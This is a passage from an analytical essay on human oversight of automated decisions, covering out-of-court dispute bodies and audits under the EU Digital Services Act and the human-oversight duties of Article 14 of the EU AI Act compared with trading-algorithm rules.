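In 7,378 of these cases, or 72 percent, the platform did not supply the content, and the centre issued a "default decision" for the user. Such a decision is procedural and does not mean the platform was wrong. The centre's staff examined the content in the remaining 2,907 cases and disagreed with the platform in 59 percent of them.

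| What the user disputed | Cases in which staff examined the content | Share in which they disagreed with the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of a post | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| A reported post that stayed up | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Suspension of an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

The centre can often examine a post that is still online by following the user's link, even if the platform sends nothing. It cannot examine a removed post or a suspended account unless the platform supplies the content. Meta did so in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes over suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. Some platforms told the centre that they could not find the content, and others sent only the text of the user's profile.

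A YouTube spokesperson, however, said the company refused in 2025 because the centre lacked the necessary privacy safeguards for sharing users' data, according to The Sun's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*. YouTube and the centre have since signed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube has sent its first cases. It still maintains that comments fall outside the DSA.

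Default decisions make the overall results look worse for platforms than they are. Maynard reports that outside bodies decided 85.5 percent of 7,770 disputes against the platform in the second half of 2025, and wonders whether stronger cases are more likely to reach that stage. Missing files probably explain much of the high rate. Appeals Centre Europe decided 88 percent of its cases for the user if default decisions are included, but 59 percent if they are not.

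Eder and colleagues report that User Rights, a dispute body based in Germany, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 percent of the proceedings it concluded. This figure can be compared with the 59 percent only if it excludes cases where the platform did not respond.

Even 59 percent is not an error rate for complaint handling. Users filed only 14,989 disputes with outside bodies in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints that platforms decided. Some of these users went directly to the outside body, so the platform had never considered a complaint from them. Many others were experts, including three campaign groups that brought more than 1,000 of the disputes over posts that had stayed up. Such groups know the rules and can choose clear violations.

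The Slovak association digiQ submitted posts that attacked Roma, migrants, religious minorities and others. The centre found that 84 percent of those it examined broke the platform's policy. Most were in Slovak, and had either escaped the platforms' automated filters or never been assessed. This fits the shortage of moderators for smaller languages, although digiQ's choice of cases also raised the percentage.

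Platforms rarely reported whether they had followed the centre's decisions, which are not binding. The centre knew of only a handful of decisions in the campaign groups' cases that platforms had carried out. In the other cases, the platform rejected the decision or did not reply. Individual users sometimes did better. A Czech photographer disputed the removal of an artistic nude in December 2025, and Meta restored it to Facebook the following March. But a manipulated news video about the war in Ukraine was still online in mid-April, although the centre had decided that it broke TikTok's rules.

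Thomas Hughes, the centre's chief executive, sees recurring failures across thousands of disputes. He did not go as far as accusing the platforms of systematically breaking the DSA, Courthouse News reported. The law requires platforms to engage with the outside bodies in good faith. A platform that examines a decision and rejects it may be acting in good faith, but that is harder to say of one that never sends the file.

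### Enforcement of the duty to handle complaints

The European Commission opened proceedings against Meta on 30 April 2024. In October 2025 it objected that users could not attach documents to their appeals and did not appear able to explain them, as EUbusiness reported. Meta still reversed more than a third of contested decisions in that half-year. Many of its mistakes must have been visible from the post or account alone. Mistakes that depend on context, such as a historical photograph or a quotation from someone else, would have been harder to find.

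Under the commitments that the European Commission accepted, Meta has until the end of March 2027 to fix both faults. That is nearly three years after the case began. The commitments settle this part of the case without a fine or a formal finding that Meta broke the law, but if Meta breaks them, the Commission can fine it up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

The commitments also cover the earlier step of reporting illegal content. Users will reach the reporting form within two clicks, down from between 11 and 20, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). The rest of the investigation continues and covers deceptive advertisements and disinformation, the visibility of political content, and a tool for monitoring elections.

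National regulators can act too. In November 2025, Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, opened an investigation into whether X let users appeal when it refused to remove a post they had reported, and whether it told them they could. This part of Article 20 affects many people. The Danish centre calculated that Facebook took only nine moderation actions for every 100 items that users reported as illegal, and Instagram 19. X took 64, so it left a smaller share of reports without action, but the users who made those reports still need a way to object.

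Meta's changes will allow a rough test of whether users' explanations affect how often it reverses its decisions. Its transparency report for the second half of 2027 will be the first to cover six full months with the new form. If users send in documents and the reversal rate stays near 36 percent, the Commission will have reason to ask whether anyone reads them.

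## Supervising the whole moderation system instead of single decisions

A platform cannot learn from complaints alone how often its decisions are wrong, because users choose which decisions to contest. It could find out by having experts check a random sample. Some legal scholars argue that people should exercise most of their control over the rules and software that produce millions of decisions, and put less effort into hearing each complaint.

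### The case against relying on appeals

Douek (2022), in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, objects to the common view of platforms as court systems, where moderators apply rules to one post after another and users can appeal. Lawmakers who see moderation this way give users more rights to be notified of decisions, to receive reasons and to appeal. Douek calls the result "accountability theatre", because correcting individual errors leaves their causes in place.

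The most important moderation decisions are often about policy, and platforms make them before anyone posts anything. In early 2025 Meta changed its policies to allow more derogatory language, according to Tech Policy Press' *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA*. If a user reports an insult that the new policy allows and Meta leaves it up, the user can complain, but the reviewer has to apply the same policy.

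Douek told Hendrix (2022) on the podcast *The Sunday Show* that Facebook had probably made about 300,000 removal decisions while they were talking. No system gets all of those right, so a platform has to choose which errors it prefers. Early in the pandemic, Facebook banned advertisements for masks and also removed posts by volunteers who were sewing them. A looser filter would have left the volunteers' posts up but let through more advertisements for possibly counterfeit masks. An appeal can restore one volunteer's post, but only the people who set the filter can choose between the two kinds of error.

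Appeals also favour some interests over others. Facebook's Oversight Board, which the company set up to review selected decisions, once reported 20 appeals to restore a user's own post for every appeal to remove someone else's. People care more about their own posts, and Douek sees no reason to think that Facebook wrongly removes posts 20 times as often as it wrongly leaves them up.

She would rather prevent errors than correct them afterwards. One of her proposals is to separate the staff who enforce the rules from colleagues who lobby governments or try to increase the number of users, since reporting on Facebook had described such colleagues interfering in decisions. RTS 6 requires trading firms to separate risk control from their traders for a similar reason.

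Griffin and Stallman reach a similar conclusion on Verfassungsblog, because they expect overworked moderators to rubber-stamp the software's decisions. They would have a small team of policy experts study representative samples and give detailed feedback. The experts need to see what triggered the software, and their feedback must be usable by engineers. If the software confuses news reports about terrorism with recruitment propaganda, an expert can identify the features that distinguish them, which improves later decisions about such posts.

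Griffin and Stallman would still let people who lose their whole account appeal to a human reviewer, perhaps excluding spammers and holders of duplicate accounts. If the ban was a mistake, the reviewer should also correct the labels on the posts used to train the software.

### What a sample of 2,400 decisions can reveal

Suppose a platform makes a million decisions and experts check a random sample of 2,400. They find 120 errors, or 5 percent. The usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 2,400), which is about 0.9 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 4.1 and 5.9 percent. The precision depends almost entirely on the sample size, so 2,400 checks would give nearly the same margin of error for ten million decisions.

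At five minutes each, the checks take 25 eight-hour shifts, while checking all one million decisions would take more than 10,000. If 30 of the 120 errors are news reports that the software mistook for propaganda, the platform has probably made about 12,500 such mistakes in the million decisions. Correcting the software would prevent a similar number in the next million, including ones that nobody would have complained about.

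The calculation assumes the experts are right, and it works badly for small groups. Suppose 0.1 percent of the decisions concern posts in Maltese, and the software gets 40 percent of those wrong.

| | All decisions | Decisions on posts in Maltese |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Error rate | 5% | 40% |
| Wrong decisions | 50,000 | 400 |
| Expected in the sample | 2,400 | 2 or 3 |
| Wrong decisions expected in the sample | 120 | 1 |

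The experts can learn almost nothing from one wrong decision out of two or three. The overall error rate doesn't help either, because it would rise by less than 0.04 percentage points if the error rate for Maltese decisions rose from 5 to 40 percent. The platform has to sample the Maltese decisions separately. If it checked 300 of the 1,000, it could estimate their error rate to within about five percentage points. This would take 25 hours of work by someone who reads Maltese, and Meta had one Maltese-speaking moderator.

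Checking how a moderation system treats a particular group also requires someone to think of that group in advance, whereas complaints can reveal problems that no expert thought to look for. Software can record a post's language, but a platform usually doesn't know whether the author belongs to an ethnic minority.

Article 42 of the DSA requires very large platforms to publish indicators of their automated tools' accuracy for each official EU language, which should expose a gap like the one in the example. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) says auditors noted that some platforms had not published these indicators.

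Expert review of sampled decisions has disappointed in at least one large public programme. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over veterans' benefits, had a team of skilled lawyers correct legal errors in randomly chosen draft decisions, so that veterans would appeal fewer decisions to the courts and the courts would send fewer back. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, by Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, analysed more than 500,000 cases and found that the reviewed ones fared no better than the others. It concluded that the Board used the programme to reassure Congress and other overseers with an appearance of accuracy.

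That comparison cannot show whether lessons from the sample improved all the Board's decisions equally. But the lawyers reviewed individual drafts and still made no measurable difference to those cases, so expertise and random selection are evidently not enough.

### The DSA's tools for supervising a system

Under Article 34, the largest platforms and search engines must "diligently identify, analyse and assess any systemic risks" from their services every year. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) lists the risks, which include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. The companies must examine how their moderation and recommendation software affects those risks, and must assess the risks again before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on them. Article 35 requires the companies to reduce the risks they find.

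So far this resembles a trading firm's self-assessment under RTS 6, since the company examines itself. But Article 37 of the DSA also requires the platform to hire an independent auditor each year to assess its compliance and, if the opinion is not positive, recommend changes. The platform must publish the risk assessment and the audit, although it may redact sensitive information.

Article 40 gives regulators and researchers access to data. In July 2025 the European Commission adopted detailed rules under which approved researchers can obtain data that platforms do not publish, as Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* explains. A researcher who suspected a problem with moderation in Maltese could in principle draw a separate sample without waiting for the platform to investigate. National Digital Services Coordinators handle the applications, so the data is open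 to qualified specialists, not the general public.

The Commission has the strongest powers. It can demand information, require explanations of algorithms, order a platform to change its practices and impose fines. Its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in December 2025, partly concerned researchers' access to data. It has since fined the marketplace AliExpress €550 million in a case about illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). Amazon challenged the whole regime for very large platforms as disproportionate. The EU's General Court accepted that the duties were costly but upheld them, and Amazon appealed.

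### What the audits found about moderation

In the audits published in late 2025, 19 of 23 services received a negative overall opinion, but failing a single obligation is enough to make the overall opinion negative. Google reported that its auditor, EY, had found its services compliant with 331 of 352 obligations and still had to give negative overall opinions. Across all services, the share of negative opinions on individual obligations fell from 11 percent in the first year to 6 percent in the second.

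Moderation went against the trend, drawing more negative opinions than any other area in a count by KPMG, which audits some platforms itself. Auditors gave 43 percent of platforms a negative opinion on whether they told people what had happened to the content they reported. The share of platforms with a negative opinion on telling users the outcome of their complaints rose from 15 to 24 percent. Most of the faults in complaint handling were delays, such as late decisions and notices.

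Auditors gave about 90 percent of platforms a positive opinion on Article 20(6), which requires qualified staff to supervise complaint decisions, and gave the rest a positive opinion with comments. These opinions would be the best available evidence on human involvement in complaints, but the auditors did not explain what the paragraph requires, and lawyers still dispute whether a person must consider each complaint.

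In the first round, auditors mostly avoided such questions. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that EY had agreed with Meta not to give opinions on legal interpretation. EY used the text of the law as its standard and added Meta's own definitions where they existed. Facebook, for instance, defined a "timely" answer to a complaint as one given within 72 hours. If auditors treated "supervision" the same way in the second round, a platform could have passed whether its staff read every complaint or only checked the software from time to time.

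Holznagel also found little practical testing. EY inspected a submission through Facebook's reporting form and confirmed that a receipt arrived. Auditors apparently did not send many reports and record how the platform handled them, although evaluators of an earlier German law on online hate speech had done so. EY, KPMG and Deloitte declined to give an opinion on how the platforms' algorithms were designed, operated and monitored. Such an audit can confirm that a platform has a procedure for supervising its software, but not that the software works well.

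### Risks that stayed the same from year to year

Reviews of the risk assessments are mixed. KPMG considers platforms' procedures more mature now, although only about a third of the 2025 opinions on the basic duty to assess risks were positive without comments. The European Partnership for Democracy (EPD) and the Civil Liberties Union for Europe compared the first two sets of published reports and found no meaningful progress in how platforms described and addressed threats to public debate and elections (EPD, *The Digital Services Act*). The European Board for Digital Services, where national regulators meet, listed poor automated moderation and a lack of human oversight among the weaknesses in platforms' measures, according to a law firm's summary, ECIJA's *Report Article 35.2 DSA* (2025).

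The clearest example concerns fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Meta identified the risk in its first four yearly assessments, but the risk remained largely unchanged, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission believes that, among other failings, Meta did not adapt its measures to detect fake accounts created to post such advertisements in bulk. It wants Meta to give human reviewers adequate training and resources to recognise them. The finding of 3 December 2026 is preliminary, and Meta can still contest it. If the Commission is right, people at Meta knew about the risk for years and could have reduced it, but the yearly assessments did not lead them to do enough.

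Defenders of system-level supervision can answer that the assessments gave the Commission a record to use against the company. No single complaint about a fraudulent advertisement could have shown that the problem had persisted for four years. But users kept seeing the advertisements during the Commission's investigation, which opened in April 2024.

### Whether a paid auditor can contradict the platform

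Auditors do contradict the companies that pay them, as the many negative opinions show, but mostly on matters that are easy to check, such as whether a notice arrived on time. In the first round, only FTI Consulting, which audited X, gave negative opinions on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reports that FTI found X had not properly examined how its moderation and recommendation systems affected those risks. X's policy was to leave borderline posts up but show them to fewer people. FTI criticised X for treating this policy only as a safeguard, when it might also create risks.

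X refused to carry out the recommendations, arguing that the Commission was still investigating and might interpret the law differently. It then replaced its auditor, FTI, with BDO, which gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. BDO was following guidance from an industry group to which EY, KPMG and Deloitte also belong. The group reasons that the Commission may hold important evidence the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later disagrees with them. In its first audit of Facebook, EY had likewise skipped parts of Article 20, which covers the complaint procedure, because the Commission was investigating it. Holznagel finds no legal basis for such gaps.

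Changing auditors is legal, and some EU audit rules require it to protect independence. A critical auditor does not always lose the client. FTI, for example, has rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting children two years in a row, rejecting the company's argument that checking every visitor's age would drive people to less safe sites. Pornhub again declined to introduce the checks. The auditor had the information and competence to disagree, and did so publicly, but only the Commission or a national regulator could make the company change.

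The Commission can also disagree with the auditors. In the 2025 round, no auditor gave a negative opinion on researchers' access to data, partly because testing was limited and investigations were still open. Within weeks of those reports, the Commission fined X, partly over that access.

### Who gains authority, and what the banned user gets

The platform's own experts gain the most from system-level supervision. They decide which groups to sample, what counts as an error and which errors to correct first. They have more time and information than a moderator with a queue of complaints, but they have authority only if they can get the software changed. Article 41 requires a compliance function whose head is independent, reports directly to management and has some protection from dismissal. Management still decides whether to accept a change that would lose the platform money or users.

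The public gains information, but it is often late and incomplete. The Commission refused a journalist's request for X's risk assessment. Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission* reported that the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found that the Commission had wrongly relied on a general presumption of secrecy without examining the document.

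Klonick (2023), in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, objects to Douek's proposal that a US government agency oversee the quality of moderation, because the agency could use a vague standard to control speech. Douek also has reservations about the DSA. She told Hendrix that it is very difficult to judge what risk some speech poses to society, and that she would rather have platforms assess the risks to the enforcement of their own rules.

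Klonick also rejects the choice between protecting individual rights and supervising the system, and doubts that audits and compliance reports would be any less theatrical than what Douek criticises. Closer observation can make people hide more and perform more for their audience. Ari Waldman, who praised Douek's article in a Jotwell review, similarly warned of compliance that is only a performance.

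A user who has already lost something depends on Griffin and Stallman's exception. It would help a shop owner whose account the platform has closed, but not a photographer whose exhibition announcement the software hides until the event is over, although she may lose as much money.

Complaints also correct more existing mistakes than a sample does. At TikTok's rates, complaints lead to about 28,000 reversals per million decisions, while experts who check a sample of 2,400 decisions and find 120 errors directly correct only those 120. The sample is more useful for improving future decisions, but only if the experts find a common cause that engineers can fix.

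Sampling could also make individual review more reliable. A platform could draw 2,400 rejected complaints at random and have experts decide them again without seeing the original decisions. If the experts disagreed with a quarter of the rejections, the moderators' review would be failing many users, even if a moderator had approved every rejection. An outside auditor could run the same test.

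## What the EU AI Act took from the trading and platform rules

Article 14 of the AI Act sets one standard of human oversight for AI systems in fields as different as hiring, credit scoring and policing. It resembles the trading and platform rules in letting people stop the system and reverse its decisions. But the documents behind it refer mainly to data protection and product safety, and it does not apply to trading algorithms or ordinary content moderation.

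### What the overseer must be able to do

The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into service, and the deployer, which uses it. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, tell the deployer which measures to take, or both.

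Suppose an employer uses software to rank 400 job applicants. Recruitment is on the Act's high-risk list, so the software must enable the recruiter overseeing it to do five things.

| Article 14(4) | What the overseer must be able to do | What this could mean for the recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's relevant capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Knowing that the software misjudges foreign diplomas, and noticing if it ranks everyone who has one near the bottom |
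| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Remembering that a high rank does not prove an applicant is suitable |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Knowing that a score of 70 is not a 70 percent chance of success |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output | Interviewing the applicant in 200th place |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Halting the ranking before the software sends any rejections |

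The first three abilities mainly concern information and competence, and the last two concern power. The provider has to enable these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". The Commission's 2021 proposal would have required overseers to "fully understand" the system, while the final text requires them to "properly understand" its relevant capacities and limits. The new wording is more realistic, since even the developers of a large neural network cannot fully explain its outputs, but it is harder to enforce.

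Article 14 sets no minimum time for oversight. A recruiter with two hours to review 400 applicants has 18 seconds for each, and the word "effectively" is the article's only indication that this might be too little. The provider also does not have to show that overseers ever change an outcome.

The final text also includes a change to the stop button rule made during the negotiations, which requires that the system be able to halt "in a safe state", because stopping abruptly can do harm. RTS 6 addresses the same problem for trading algorithms. A safe state is easier to define for the hiring software, which can leave applications waiting, than for an algorithm partway through a trade.

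Laux and Ruschemeier believe point (b) is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and Article 14 names no other. The Commission included point (b) in its first draft in April 2021, but the drafting history barely explains why. The closest thing to an explanation is a passage where the European Parliament, referring to experiments, warned that people may trust AI "more than their own judgement". The final preamble does not include this warning.

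The provider only has to help overseers remain aware of automation bias, so a line of text on the screen might be enough to comply, but Citigroup's trader clicked past hundreds of warnings. Laux and Ruschemeier object that the provider bears this duty although the bias takes effect in the deployer's organisation, where, for example, the employer decides a recruiter's workload. A regulator would also struggle to prove that a recruiter had relied too much on a system's ranking, because that usually requires knowing what the right decision was.

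### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The system's logs must also identify them.

Suppose the software produces 1,000 false matches and each reviewer wrongly confirms 20 percent of those they see. One reviewer would confirm 200, while two reviewers judging independently would both confirm only 40. If the second reviewer could see the first one's answer and always agreed, the number would still be 200. The word "separately" therefore matters as much as the number of reviewers. Two careful people working separately may still make the same mistake when the picture is poor, so the real figure would probably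 be between 40 and 200.

The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national lawmakers consider it disproportionate. Police and border authorities are probably the main users of such systems, so lawmakers can remove the check where a false match could lead to an arrest.

When police search recordings after the event, they may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output. For a targeted search for a suspect or convicted person, they usually need authorisation from a court or a comparable authority, in advance or within 48 hours.

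### The duty to choose the right people

A well-designed system is of little use if the person overseeing it cannot challenge it. Article 26(2), as set out in the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The 2021 proposal mentioned competence, training and authority only in its non-binding preamble, and the negotiators later made them a duty.

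Deployers remain free to organise their own staff and resources, so they initially decide who is competent. According to an article published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, companies point to an organisation chart and assume that this is enough. A chart shows who has the role, but not whether that person's control is more than formal. An authority could learn more from a document that gives overseers the power to override the system and a record of how many cases each of them handles.

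Article 26(5) also requires a deployer to suspend a system if it has reason to think the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, even when used as instructed. The deployer must inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. A similar duty might have given Knight Capital's engineers a reason to disconnect the router, if the firm had told them the decision was theirs.

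### Later dates and missing standards

None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026 the EU adopted a regulation that amends the AI Act and postpones the rules for the two groups of high-risk systems, as the law firm Cuatrecasas describes in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in the areas listed in Annex III, such as hiring or credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
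| AI that is part of a product already subject to EU safety law, or is such a product itself (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Act exempts systems placed on the market before a cut-off date unless their design later changes significantly, as the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains. An old hiring tool could stay outside Article 14 for years. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

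One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them by April 2025. The two bodies missed that deadline and another in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

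The law presumes that a provider meets a requirement if it follows the corresponding harmonised standard, once the EU has published that standard in its Official Journal. Standards committees may therefore determine in practice how much time or information makes oversight "effective". On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make this work more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The international standards organisation ISO is also preparing guidelines on human oversight for all types of organisations.

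The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only which systems are high-risk. The Commission plans separate guidelines on what providers and deployers of those systems must do. Both sets are non-binding.

### What the drafting documents show

*Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025) traces human oversight through the EU papers that preceded the Act. The Commission's 2018 strategy did not use the term, but called for people to be able to retrace how a system had reached a decision. The Commission's 2019 expert group explicitly built on Article 22 of the GDPR and thought that extensive testing could make up for weaker human supervision.

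The Commission's 2020 *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* described four possible forms of oversight: a person approves a result before it takes effect, a person reviews it afterwards, a person monitors the system and can switch it off, or designers build in limits on what the system may do.

All four forms of oversight in the White Paper have counterparts in trading or content moderation. Review after the event resembles a complaint under the DSA, switching off resembles kill functionality, and built-in limits resemble pre-trade controls. But the White Paper took its examples from other fields. It illustrated the two kinds of review with refusals of social security benefits and credit cards, and the other two forms with a driverless car that has a stop button and must not drive when its sensors become unreliable.

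In Griesel and Matschak's account of these papers, the GDPR is the only existing law that serves as a model for the human role. Officials may still have drawn on the trading rules without citing them, since the Commission had itself adopted RTS 6. The DSA is a less likely source, at least for the first draft, because the Commission had proposed it only four months before the AI Act and no platform had yet applied it.

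Article 14 probably owes its form more to product safety law than to the trading and platform rules. Laux and Ruschemeier attribute the Act's focus on providers to the EU's approach to product safety, which places duties mainly on the company that supplies the product. The Act also uses standard product safety tools, such as harmonised standards, checks before sale and market surveillance authorities. Article 14's stop button has a precedent in EU machinery law, which had long required emergency stop devices.

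The AI Act's concern about machines deciding alone probably came from data protection law, but Article 14 of the Act applies it differently. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) point out in *Better together?* that earlier EU papers linked human oversight to people's autonomy, while the Act uses it to address risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Article 22 of the GDPR protects the person affected by a decision, whereas Article 14 gives powers to the person overseeing the system. A recruiter can therefore reverse an AI system's rejection of a job applicant, but the applicant cannot use Article 14 to demand a reversal.

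The Act refers in places to the older rules for finance and platforms, mainly to avoid duplication. Under Article 26(5), financial institutions meet the duty to monitor a high-risk system by following the internal governance rules in financial services law. The preamble's list of financial supervisors who should enforce the Act cites laws on banking, insurance, consumer credit and mortgages, but not MiFID II. Under the preamble, very large platforms that follow the DSA's rules on managing risk are also presumed to meet certain duties for AI in their services. These passages coordinate the laws but do not show that one inspired another.

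### How similar the rules are

Even without evidence of borrowing, the likenesses are useful, because experience with the older rules suggests where Article 14 may fail.

| Form of control | AI Act | MiFID II and RTS 6 | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping | The overseer can halt the system in a safe state | The firm can cancel all its unexecuted orders and shut down an algorithm | No duty to have a stop function |
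| Competence | Overseers need competence, training, authority and support | Risk and compliance staff need skill and authority to challenge traders | Qualified staff supervise decisions on complaints |
| Self-assessment | Most providers of listed systems check their own compliance before sale | Firms assess their algorithms every year | Very large platforms assess systemic risks every year and hire an outside auditor |
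| Review of single decisions | The overseer can reverse any output, and two people normally confirm a biometric match | No general duty to review single orders | Users can complain, and software alone may not decide the complaint |
| Limits in advance | Built-in constraints, but only in the preamble | Binding limits on the price, value and volume of orders | None |

The closest match between the AI Act and the earlier rules is the competence requirement. RTS 6 and the AI Act each require one person to have both skill and authority. In trading, this person works in risk or compliance and challenges the trader, while in the recruitment example the overseer may be the software's ordinary user.

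The Act's widest gap is in limits set in advance. Its preamble mentions constraints that the system cannot override, which would be close to a hard block, but only "where appropriate", and the preamble is not binding. Hard blocks stopped more than half of Citigroup's mistaken basket without anyone noticing the error. Article 14 focuses on a person noticing that something is wrong, but the people watching at Knight and Citigroup noticed too late or not at all.

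The laws also differ on whether a human role changes which rules apply. Under the GDPR, Article 22 does not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, so a company has an incentive to add a person and call their role meaningful. The European Commission has tried to avoid this incentive in its draft guidelines on the AI Act. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, and a provider cannot make a listed system low-risk "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". The human role can still help show that the system only prepares a decision or does a narrow procedural task, which may exempt it. ESMA takes a similar view of traders who approve computer-built orders.

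### Why trading and moderation are outside Article 14

In an October 2020 resolution, the European Parliament asked the Commission for a law on AI and included trading and brokering among the uses it considered high-risk. The Commission left them out of its proposal. The Act's final list of high-risk uses covers eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and essential services. It includes some financial uses, such as credit scoring of individuals and the pricing of life and health insurance. According to the draft guidelines, the credit-scoring category excludes systems that assess only companies.

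Most of the uses listed in the AI Act concern decisions about a particular person, which helps explain why trading is omitted. A faulty trading algorithm mainly harms the firm that runs it and other investors. An investor who loses savings in a flash crash may see little difference between the two kinds of harm, but the loss doesn't come from a decision about that investor. MiFID II also already covered the risks of algorithmic trading.

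ESMA says trading is currently excluded and notes that the Commission reviews the list every year. The Commission can add uses on its own, but only within the eight areas and only if they endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Trading fits neither condition well, so Parliament and the member states would probably have to amend the Act to include it. For now, the Act imposes few duties on trading software that meets its definition of AI. One example is the duty to tell people that they are dealing with a machine.

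Content moderation came closer to being included in the Act's list of high-risk systems. In June 2023 the Parliament voted to add the recommender systems that very large social media platforms use to select the posts each user sees. Article 14 would then have required the platforms to design those systems for human oversight. The proposal covered only recommendations of users' posts, so it probably would not have applied to software that deletes posts. The negotiators dropped the proposal from the final Act, leaving recommender systems to be regulated mainly under the DSA.

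Elections are the main exception. The Act lists AI intended to influence how people vote. According to EPD's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), the draft guidelines include specialised recommender systems that target political advertisements but exclude general ones that also recommend political content, even though these can influence opinions in practice. EPD wants the Commission to clarify how the guidelines treat moderation and recommender systems that a platform has tuned to promote or suppress electoral content. It expects the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

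Providers of trading and moderation software therefore don't have to design it so that users remain aware of automation bias, whereas providers of recruitment software will have to from December 2027. A moderator who approves hundreds of automated decisions a day seems at least as exposed to this bias as a recruiter.

### Whether the Act demands more than MiFID II

Azzutti (2024) argues in *AI Governance in Algorithmic Trading* that the Act's requirements for providers of high-risk systems are more prescriptive, and potentially better, than MiFID II's requirements for firms that trade by algorithm. Azzutti would like financial law to adopt the Act's approach and classify uses of AI in trading by risk.

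MiFID II places its duties on the trading firm, while the Act's provider rules would apply to the company that supplies the algorithm. A software company that is not an investment firm has no direct duties under Article 17, so almost any rule for providers would add to its duties. A small trading firm may struggle to get what it needs from a large supplier by contract, whereas the Act would make the supplier directly responsible for the design. A firm that builds its own algorithm would have both sets of duties, because the Act also counts a company as a provider if it puts a system into service under its own name.

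Azzutti's claim is convincing for software design. The Act regulates the quality of a system's training data, its technical documentation, its accuracy and its cybersecurity, while RTS 6 does not mention AI. For systems that keep learning, a provider can describe planned changes in its first assessment, and a substantial change outside that description requires a new assessment. This could limit the gradual drift that ESMA worries about in algorithms that firms keep recalibrating. The duty to provide appropriate interface tools might also have improved Citigroup's warning box.

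RTS 6 is more exact than the Act about software that is already running. It requires an alert within five seconds and tests at twice the recent peak of messages and trades, while the Act requires overseers to be able to "duly monitor" the system. RTS 6 also prescribes the types of limit that must block an order, although firms choose the figures. A supervisor can quickly test whether a firm meets the five-second deadline, but whether someone could "duly monitor" a system is open to argument. Standards may eventually add figures for some high-risk systems, though a deadline that suits a power grid would make little sense for recruitment.

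A trading firm must reassess its algorithms every year, while the AI Act requires a formal assessment before a system goes on the market and again after a substantial change. Providers must also monitor their systems in use, but most never need an outsider to confirm their assessment. Knight's internal review found the firm compliant, which is a reason for caution about self-assessment.

### Lessons the Act did not use

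RTS 6 requires a second person to monitor trading who does not report to the trader. Article 14 of the AI Act has no such requirement, so a recruiter who uses an AI system to rank applicants can be its only overseer, and may report to a manager who bought the software to save time. Corrêa and colleagues criticise the Act for not providing for oversight by the organisation as a whole, and for not specifying how long human oversight should last.

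Trading firms must also decide in advance how to use their kill functionality and test their emergency arrangements every year. The AI Act requires a stop button but doesn't require overseers to practise using it. An overseer who has never pressed it may not know what will happen to the cases in progress, and so is likely to hesitate.

The Act also does not require deployers to publish how often overseers change a result. Platforms must publish complaint figures, and although these are flawed, outsiders can see from them that YouTube reverses a much smaller share of contested decisions than TikTok. Deployers of high-risk AI must keep the system's logs for at least six months, but applicants and researchers have no general right to see them. Outsiders might therefore not find out if a company's recruiters always followed the system's ranking.

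A rejected job applicant has less recourse under the AI Act than a Facebook user whose post has been removed has under the DSA. The employer must tell her that it uses a high-risk system, and if the decision significantly affects her, she has a right to an explanation of the system's role. She can also complain to a market surveillance authority. But the Act does not require the employer to reconsider her application, whereas Article 20 of the DSA requires Facebook to reconsider a removal.

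She would have to turn to Article 22 of the GDPR for that, and it helps her only if the recruiter had no meaningful part in the decision. She might have a strong claim if the recruiter spent 18 seconds on her application and accepted the ranking, but she would have to find out that this had happened.

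## The argument that the rules only formalised human control

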